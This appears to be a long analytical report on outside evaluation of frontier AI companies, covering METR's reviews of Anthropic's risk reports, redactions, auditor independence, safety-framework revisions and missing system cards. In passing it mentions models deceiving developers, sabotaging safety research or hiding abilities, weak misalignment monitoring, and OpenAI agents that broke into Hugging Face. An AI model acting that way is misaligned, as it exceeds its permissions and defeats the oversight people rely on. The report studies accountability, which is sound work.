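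METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. METR also reviewed Anthropic's planned changes to the report, but in its updated review it still found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

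The October review covered misalignment in high-stakes settings, which Anthropic had rated as a low risk in its August report. Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the rating was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

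Examples that Anthropic had redacted from the public version also led METR's reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public can see that a company has redacted a passage, but not whether the missing text would make the company look better or worse. In this case, METR could say that Anthropic would look worse. METR reported no changes by Anthropic before this review came out. METR made minor wording changes after feedback from Anthropic, and says that none of its conclusions changed.

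METR agreed with the rating all three times, each time partly for reasons outside Anthropic's argument about alignment and safeguards. Those reasons may not apply to later models. A new model has no record of safe public use on the day of its release, and a model used only inside the company, such as Model 2, may never have one. Limited ability also becomes a weaker reason with each generation. A company could truthfully summarize all three reviews as "METR agreed with our assessment", but that summary would omit the most useful findings.

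### An assessment with most of its evidence removed

In November METR published two more documents about Anthropic: a review of the August report's section on automated research, and METR's own assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. Both drew on a private version of the August report and extensive internal data.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, which METR could notice only because it had read the private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's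 leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but readers probably wouldn't have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

METR had access for its own assessment from August 12 to October 29. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and it interviewed researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

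Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the public evidence is a composite benchmark score, which rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

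The public numbers are therefore consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR settled on "about twice" with the help of evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where the gaps are, but they have only METR's judgment of what the redacted evidence shows. When readers can't see the evidence behind an attestation, it works much like a declaration from someone with less at stake than the company.

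People who favor outside assessment disagree about how much this matters. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, as financial auditors do. They think companies can't replace such audits by publishing more, because they have good reasons to keep many details confidential and interpreting the details takes expertise.

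Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, thinks it is too early for that model. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could make the difficult judgments themselves. Publishing would also let rival companies copy what works and make it easier to spot an evaluator who is too friendly to the company paying or hosting it.

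Cotra has the better argument for now. An accountant's one-page opinion is useful because other accountants, applying the same rules to the same books, should reach a similar one. METR's team didn't agree unanimously about Anthropic's rate of progress after seeing the same evidence, which suggests the field has no such rules yet. But Cotra's approach requires companies to allow publication, and they may give evaluators less access if they expect the results to be published. Cotra offers METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as a good example, but even that included only an appendix on methods, not the prompts METR had used.

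### AI Assurance Levels

Since outside assessments vary so much, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Speak mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
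| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An audit's level describes how thorough the audit is, whatever its verdict. An AAL-1 audit can find serious problems, and a company could pass an AAL-1 audit but fail an AAL-2 audit.

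Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest level. They also write that frontier AI auditing as they define it "does not yet exist", so they may mean that the review met the AAL-1 standard without being a full audit. Three of the paper's many authors worked at METR. The March and May 2026 reviews are similar enough to belong at AAL-1 too. The October review is a weaker example because METR saw only the internal report.

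METR's test of GPT-5 also fits AAL-1, since it covered one model and relied on the checklist. The Frontier Risk Report came closer to AAL-2 because METR examined how whole companies used AI internally and saw a good deal of non-public evidence. But METR still depended on questionnaires and on what each company chose to supply. The November assessment had the deepest access, but it addressed only one question about one company.

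None of these exercises comes near AAL-4. In every case, a company determined to mislead METR could probably have done so by leaving something out of its answers or data. There is no sign that any company did, but each of METR's conclusions depends on the assumption that the company involved did not.

An attestation can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. In its November review, METR agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. By the time METR published the review, more than sixteen weeks had passed and Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. Anyone who cites the review as evidence about Anthropic's current models is applying it to models METR didn't examine.

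### Who pays, and who can block publication

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. By August 2026, it had raised commitments of about $71 million from other sources in six months.

METR needs the companies' cooperation. Of the 15 evaluation reports on its list, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission. An evaluator that loses a company's goodwill can't test that company's closed models before they are public.

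Other evaluators do take the companies' money. In September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledged there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. It also said pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

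Accenture has a further conflict of interest because it helps companies and governments adopt AI and benefits when customers trust the models. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Accenture has many other clients, so the fee is probably a smaller problem than its interest in selling AI. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, and that people who move between the two wait before starting their new job.

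Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic can't take away. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges suggests that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

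METR's record is some evidence against capture, because a captured evaluator would be unlikely to write that Anthropic's report didn't support its own conclusion. A skeptic could reply that METR has endorsed the overall rating every time, and that the rating is what matters most to the company. The reviews can't settle this, since METR would also have endorsed the ratings if they were correct. Gyges has a stronger argument about power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but Anthropic can ask its evaluators to leave, which a bank can't do with its supervisor.

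A company's rights over the text have differed from one project to the next:

| METR's work | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Approve the release of non-public evidence, or withdraw without public notice |
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Approve or reject the published text |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment case, October 2026 | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
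| Assessment and review of automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact non-public information, though METR could disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on it |

An unused veto still affects what readers learn. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, but if it had vetoed it, the public might never have known the review existed. The statement "The company made no changes" can appear only on reviews the company allowed. Reviewers who know a veto exists may also soften their wording, perhaps without noticing.

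Anthropic loosened its terms for outside evaluators in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), dated October 15, announced that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions about safety. The company also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does.

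Such access could make the rarest kind of outside assessment much more common. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to watch models during training, follow decisions about development and release, talk to employees and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. They could notice that a safeguard isn't running for a group of users, which no reader of a risk report could do. Even ordinary requests from outsiders can help: while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found the cybersecurity incident it had missed.

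Anthropic has given up its veto over what evaluators publish, and Boero's headline tells readers that the company won't be able to silence the evaluators. But Anthropic can still redact their reports. Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its assessment of automated research with most of the best evidence removed. Anthropic had used its right to redact without blocking any conclusion. A company with that right can remove the evidence readers need to check a conclusion, even if the conclusion itself is published.

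### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

An outside finding improves safety only if someone acts on it. In November 2026, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* searched for public evidence that companies respond to such findings. The four researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, and extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. They kept the 211 that were empirical, reflected badly on an identifiable model or developer, and might indicate a credible safety hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

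Of these, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each one, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly credited the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 (86%).

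The 86% of problems counted as having no response may include some that companies fixed quietly, or described fixing in a system card without crediting the outsider. Companies have reasons to fix flaws quietly, since announcing a fix can reveal a weakness that attackers might still exploit elsewhere. If companies had silently fixed half of these 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. Companies had also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

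The study may be too generous in other ways. A documented response is usually the company's own account of what it did, so some of the 25 fixes the researchers counted may not have worked. The study also covers only published evaluations, so if a company can block a critical report, neither the finding nor the company's inaction will appear in the data. The percentage also depends on judgments about which risks were significant and which responses were proportionate, so other researchers might arrive at a somewhat different figure.

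The Belfer researchers conclude that there is limited public evidence that companies consistently respond in ways outsiders can attribute and verify. Their conclusion is well supported. The shortage of evidence is itself a problem, because an outsider who reports a serious flaw usually can't find out whether the company fixed it. Governments did little better. The researchers found that public policy had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

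They also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommended formal arrangements for response, repair and follow-up. METR's paired reviews in March and May are a modest form of follow-up. METR recorded its objections to the original report and judged the revision separately, so a reader can see that Anthropic's changes to the argument about automated research did not change METR's verdict.

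## Promises in safety frameworks and whether anything shows they were kept

Nobody can measure a promise in a safety framework when a company makes it, so this report labels only the support for any later claim that the company kept it.

Many promises in safety frameworks commit the company to adding certain safeguards if a model reaches a threshold. To show that it kept such a promise, the company has to support claims about both whether the model reached the threshold and whether the safeguards were in place. Vague wording on either point can make the promise impossible to check.

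Promises with dates are the easiest to check, but few of the important promises are that simple. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave itself until May 10, 2025 to finish its draft framework. Çelebi (2025), citing the watchdog group The Midas Project, reported four days after the deadline that xAI had missed it. xAI published the finished framework on August 20.

### Two promises traced to a system card

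OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires special safeguards for a model with "High" capability in cybersecurity. Some guard against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The promise still stands. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework on its legal obligations in May and called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

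The promise was tested in February 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. In the model's card, OpenAI wrote that this was its first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". It chose that rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. The Midas Project then alleged that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place before the launch, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It reads the framework, as it had said in the card, as requiring these safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous".

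OpenAI offers no test of the misalignment safeguards, only its view that the promise didn't require them. That view is a declaration, and it depends on a further judgment that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI deserves some credit for stating its interpretation in the card, but it clarified the promise only when the time came to keep it. A company that can do that will rarely have to admit breaking a promise. Someone who read only "activating the associated safeguards" would probably assume that the disputed safeguards were included. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* covers the case under the heading "Evading the rules".

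In July, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the misalignment safeguards, this time for models it used on a large scale internally. The closest thing to outside evidence is the exercise in which METR and Redwood Research learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, but that finding doesn't settle what the framework required.

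xAI made a promise that was much easier to check. As Zhu (2026) shows in *Silent Revision*, a study of how companies change their frameworks, xAI's December 2025 version made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a benchmark that tests whether models lie. A reader can check this promise by comparing one test result with one half, so a claim that xAI kept it would rest on measurement, though with xAI as the tester. xAI does publish safety test results and ties them to its framework, in both xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

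A breach can also be identified when a policy's terms are specific. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI violated its August 2025 policy almost immediately by releasing Grok Code Fast 1. The evidence came from the company's own documents.

A promise can be easy to check and still demand little. A model that lied 49% of the time, for example, would have met xAI's condition. In June 2026, without publishing an explanation, xAI replaced the number with a general statement that it decides whether each risk is acceptable. Any claim by xAI that it has met its own criteria is now a declaration.

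### Twelve frameworks scored against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues measured how much companies promise by scoring twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks and how it governs that process, with the four areas weighted equally. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with "we may consider" earning less than "we will". Two researchers divided up the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. The team published a quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores.

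Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so most could promise far more by using provisions that already exist. The gap between the median and the best provisions combined was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. All twelve companies scored zero on one criterion that matters for attestations, a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

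The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational because they come from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. Three other facts affect how to read the ranking. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, which put Meta (21%) slightly ahead of Google DeepMind (20%). AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues also scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. Finally, they disclose that their organization, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

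A score based only on the text of a safety framework can't show whether the company does what it wrote, and it underrates a company whose practices are better than its paperwork. It also doesn't show whether the promised process is any good. A company could earn points for defining a capability threshold but set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example of poor follow-through because it committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card.

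In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts gave Anthropic the best grade for safety frameworks, a B-, and gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework, so there were no framework promises to check. The index also criticizes xAI for having no procedure that connected a crossed threshold to a decision about deployment.

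### The White House commitments

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments on AI from 15 companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether all 16 companies had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

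The average score was 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. Both versions of the paper have 53.3% in the results section, but their abstracts have 53% and 54%, and the journal's abstract page has 52%. The company scores printed in the results section average 52.5%, probably because Adobe's score of 36.7% is a misprint. It is out of order in a list that otherwise runs from high to low at that point. A score of 50% for Adobe would make the average exactly 53.3%, and would also match the separate average for the companies that signed at the same time as Adobe.

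Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and would let a thief run it. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9% in their results, but that can't be right. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, each meeting two of the three indicators. Even if Amazon and Google, the only other companies to score above zero, had also met two each, the average would have been below 21%. If they met one each, the average is 17%.

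A zero means that the search found no public document sufficient to show that the company had met an indicator. The claim that the eleven companies at zero kept the promise is therefore unsupported, but it may still be true. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have guarded its weights well and published nothing about it. Publishing too much could help a thief, but security doesn't justify complete silence, since at least one company published enough to meet each indicator.

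A point doesn't prove good conduct either. Because the researchers used only the companies' own documents, many points record declarations. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it partners with Thorn, a group that fights child sexual abuse, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of such abuse. The average for labeling AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, partly because companies without models that generate audio or images passed automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 83.9%.

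In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had "established a governance structure to uphold procedural commitments" and described the teams involved. A reader can learn from this who is responsible, but not whether the structure has ever stopped or changed anything.

### Promises that change between versions

A company can also withdraw a promise before it has to act on it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Anthropic explained at length why it had done so, which lets readers dispute its reasons. When a company changes a promise without mentioning it, readers may never notice.

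Zhu measured how often that happens. He collected the public versions of twelve companies' frameworks, along with each company's own account of its revisions, such as a changelog or an announcement. Seven companies had published at least two labeled versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope or threshold, who was responsible for it, how firmly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result.

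For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. If so, the change was announced. If the account identified the kind of commitment but not the direction or substance of the change, it was partially announced. Otherwise it was silent. This gives two rates:

strict silent revision rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

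lenient silent revision rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

xAI published no account for any of its four pairs, so the rates cover the other eight. Those pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. The strict rate is therefore 64% and the lenient rate 30%. These examples show the difference:

| Company | Earlier promise or threshold | Later version | Company's account | Zhu's label |
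|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Continue to enable outside research and government access to models | An optional clause on outside evaluation | No mention in a list of twelve changes | Silent |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress accelerating to, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | AI progress accelerating substantially from "historical rates" | It had "sharpened" its capability levels | Partially announced |
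| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months | It was "adjusting the update cadence" | Partially announced |
| Meta | Do not release a model that reaches the "high" risk threshold | Deploy it if safeguards reduce the risk enough | Stated the change directly | Announced |

Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them out of the framework. The share falls to about 48% of all material changes when the 173 new commitments are included. Neither percentage shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because a broken pause pledge counts the same as a less frequent review.

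The percentages are still useful for judging what companies say about their revisions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks. Zhu found that 30 of the 32 changes to existing commitments in that revision loosened them. Both statements can be true, but few people who read only the announcement would have guessed Zhu's finding.

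Companies reported weakened commitments less clearly than strengthened ones. On the strict reading, their accounts failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. So companies mentioned the general area of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but were less likely to make the direction of the change clear. Zhu draws no conclusion about their motives.

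The surest remedy for unreported changes is a redline, a copy of the framework with every edit marked. Anthropic has published five. Zhu traced one in full and found that it marked all five material changes, two of which Anthropic's written summaries failed to identify. But Anthropic didn't publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision, which contained 86 material changes. On the strict reading, its account of that revision didn't mention 58 of them. One of these unmentioned changes removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

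### How reliable the revision study is

Claude helped with the first round of coding, and Zhu then reviewed the doubtful cases. He had the same model repeat the coding three times. The repeat runs agreed closely on which changes were material (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.92 to 0.94), but less on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent (0.76 to 0.80). Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, and their agreement with Zhu's labels on how changes were announced was only 0.59 and 0.60, below the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, which directly affects the strict rate.

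The lenient rate's own weakness is that it depends heavily on how Zhu classified the changes. It fell from 53% to 30% when he re-examined the cases on which the repeat runs had disagreed with him, mainly because he moved many changes from "silent" to "partially announced". The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

The study's main limitation is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who wrote the coding rules, knew what he expected to find and settled the disputes. The other coders were all versions of Claude, so they may read the texts in the same way, and the company that makes Claude is one of those studied. The general finding, that companies' accounts leave out a large share of material changes, is more secure than either percentage. Zhu released the texts and the coding sheet, so other people can repeat the work, which would be worth doing because California and the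 European Union now require companies to account for revisions.

### Missing and late system cards

A claim that a company has not published a promised card needs a date, because the card may appear later. This table covers releases that drew attention because they had no card of their own at launch.

| Model | Launch | What happened to the card |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Google published one later |
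| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | OpenAI said it wouldn't publish a separate card because this wasn't a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | xAI had published one by November |
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | xAI published one later |

Critics told Fortune (2025) that Google's delay broke promises it had made to the White House and at an international summit. Google replied that a report was forthcoming, and it later published one, but people had already started using the model without being able to consult it. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI said it had run internal evaluations of Grok 4. Outsiders had only that statement to rely on until Grok 4's card appeared.

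A company can also publish a model card without fulfilling the purpose of the promise. Forkast reported that Grok 4.5 was released with no card and no safety benchmarks. SpaceXAI, as xAI now also calls itself, has since published a card for it, but describes the card's primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities. It has also published a card for the next model, Grok 4.6. Readers looking for evidence about danger have to check a card's contents, because the title "model card" is little guide to what it contains.

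The other companies in the table now publish cards regularly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists cards and updates for the GPT-6 family, and even a card for an image classifier. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an online collection, includes recent models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. However, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026 without its own card, although the related GPT-5.4 Thinking had one.

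For most new models, comparing the model cards is the harder problem. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) point out in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that companies choose different tests, and that even scores on a shared benchmark may come from different versions of it or from models with different tools. A company can therefore keep its promise to publish safety results and still leave readers unable to tell whether its model is safer than a competitor's.

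## How often claims outrun their support

Most of the weakly supported claims described so far were found because someone had a reason to look closely at a particular document, so they don't show how common such claims are. Six studies have counted something related, but they used different units and tests.

Two audits from 2026 assessed individual claims. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded the support for 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined whether readers could validate 61 claims using only what the developer had released with them. Only the abstracts appear on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, and a search found neither full paper.

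The other four studies examined reporting and disclosure rather than starting from claims. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected test scores and recorded who had reported each one and with what settings. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored evaluation reports on how thoroughly they explained details such as who did the testing. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored how detailed the reporting was on seven topics, including bias and carbon emissions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on what they disclose.

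| Study | Unit | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahule | A claim | How well the evidence supports it | 38.1% well supported, 20.1% unsubstantiated |
| Chaudhury | A claim | Whether readers can verify it from released material | 21% directly verifiable |
| Reuel and colleagues, *Evaluation Cards* | A model's results on a benchmark | Who reported them, and with what settings | 98.2% have only one reporting party |
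| Staufer and colleagues | An evaluation report | Thoroughness on nine items, each from 0 to 2 | Average of 0.86 |
| Reuel and colleagues, social impacts | A report's treatment of a topic | Detail, from 0 to 3 | 0.77 for developers, 2.64 for outsiders |
| Wan and colleagues | A company | 100 indicators of disclosure | Average of 40.69 out of 100 |

### The two audits of claims

Mahule took the 412 claims from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same tests on many models. Of these claims, 41.8% fell in the middle of the scale, between well supported and unsubstantiated. Safety claims had weaker support than the rest, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

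The abstract doesn't give the number of safety claims. The smallest number that fits both percentages is 57. If there were 57, the 95% confidence interval around 26.3% is about 17% to 39%, so the gap between safety claims and the others could be much smaller or larger than it looks.

The sample also limits what the audit can show about leading companies. Most models on Hugging Face can be downloaded, whereas the longest system cards cover models that companies keep on their own servers. HELM's reports, which come from outside testers whose main job is to document tests, may have raised the average. If so, fewer than 38.1% of the developers' own claims were well supported.

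Safety documentation on Hugging Face looks better when studies count topics instead of claims. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at the platform's 500 most-downloaded models and found safety-specific fields for 75.2% of them. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports some form of safety evaluation in about 65% of 100 cards. But these counts include any card that raises the subject. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often consisted of general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, and didn't explain how anyone had tested the model.

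Chaudhury's sample is closer to the documents discussed here. The 61 claims came from 16 public documents by 12 developers and concerned performance and reliability as well as safety. Chaudhury checked each claim against six criteria for reproducibility. The claims that failed did so mostly because the wording was ambiguous, the description of the test was incomplete, or readers could not get what they needed to evaluate the claim.

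This test is demanding. A company that carefully studied weapons knowledge but withheld the questions for good reason would fail it, as would one that ran no study. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and the percentage is rough because it is based on 61 claims.

How rough can be calculated. If 13 of the 61 claims passed, which is the only whole number that gives 21%, the share *p* is 0.213. A standard way to put a 95% interval around a share from a small sample is the Wilson interval:

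(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *n* is the number of claims, 61, and *z* is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The formula gives 0.230 plus or minus 0.101, or about 13% to 33%. (The simpler textbook formula gives 11% to 32%, but it is unreliable with small samples. If no claims had passed, it would give an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly zero.) Chaudhury's result is therefore compatible with anywhere from about one in eight to one in three claims being verifiable.

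### Who reports the scores

*Evaluation Cards* draws on a much larger dataset of about 102,000 results from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. That party is often an outsider who runs a leaderboard rather than the model's developer. Developers were the sole source for 15.1% of the combinations on agent benchmarks and only 0.8% of those on safety benchmarks.

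The 0.8% is probably low because of which tests get into such a collection. Anyone can run a public safety benchmark on a model they can use, but many of the most important results in a system card come from tests that only the company can run, such as Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns.

Reuel and colleagues also checked for the settings a reader would need to rerun each test. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model and metric. The limit on answer length was missing for 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, for 93.9%. For 180 combinations that both the developer and an outsider reported, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none.

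The exact zero may be too low, because much of the collection comes from software that converts or copies published results and could miss a setting that a company mentions only in the text of a long PDF. Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps to the public record rather than to their platform. Even if a few settings were lost, the outsiders' figure is also low, at 16.6%, so poor reporting isn't limited to companies.

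When several organizations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases, or 51.9%. This supports the worry that a single reported score can mislead. But the threshold is the same for every benchmark and ignores sampling error, so some scores on small benchmarks would differ that much by chance. The choice of denominator matters even more, because the share falls to 7.2% among all combinations with more than one reporting party, including those where the parties' scores may not be directly comparable.

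### Detail in evaluation reports

Staufer and colleagues chose 20 evaluation reports on leading models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside bodies, and scored each on nine items. The reports did best on limitations (1.30 out of 2) and on what the evaluation covered (1.25). They did worst on the access and resources the testers had (0.35) and on integrity (0.15), which covers how the testers were chosen and paid. Seventeen of the 20 reports gave no information on integrity, and none earned full marks for it.

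Readers need these details to judge how much an outside assessment is worth, so their absence is a weakness. The scores measure only disclosure, though, so a report that said nobody had reviewed it and explained why would get full marks for review. Disclosure also varied within companies. Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44, which covers most of the range across all 20 reports.

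The gap between developers and outsiders seems much larger on social impacts. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with their model releases, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. A report scored 0 on a topic for no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention such as "We check for X", 2 for a result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

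Much of that gap comes from how the study selected and scored its sources. The researchers searched for outside work topic by topic and accepted only peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards. A developer's report scored zero on any of the seven topics it left out. A paper about bias alone could average at most 0.43 across all seven topics, so the researchers must have scored outsiders only on the topics they had chosen to study. The comparison mainly shows that specialists write about their specialty in more detail than developers write about all seven topics.

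The Audit Cards scores offer a fairer comparison, because Staufer and colleagues judged every report on the same nine items. The seven reports from outside bodies average about 0.97 out of 2, and the 13 from developers about 0.80. The sample is small and hand-picked, but it gives little reason to think that outsiders explain their work three times as well as developers do.

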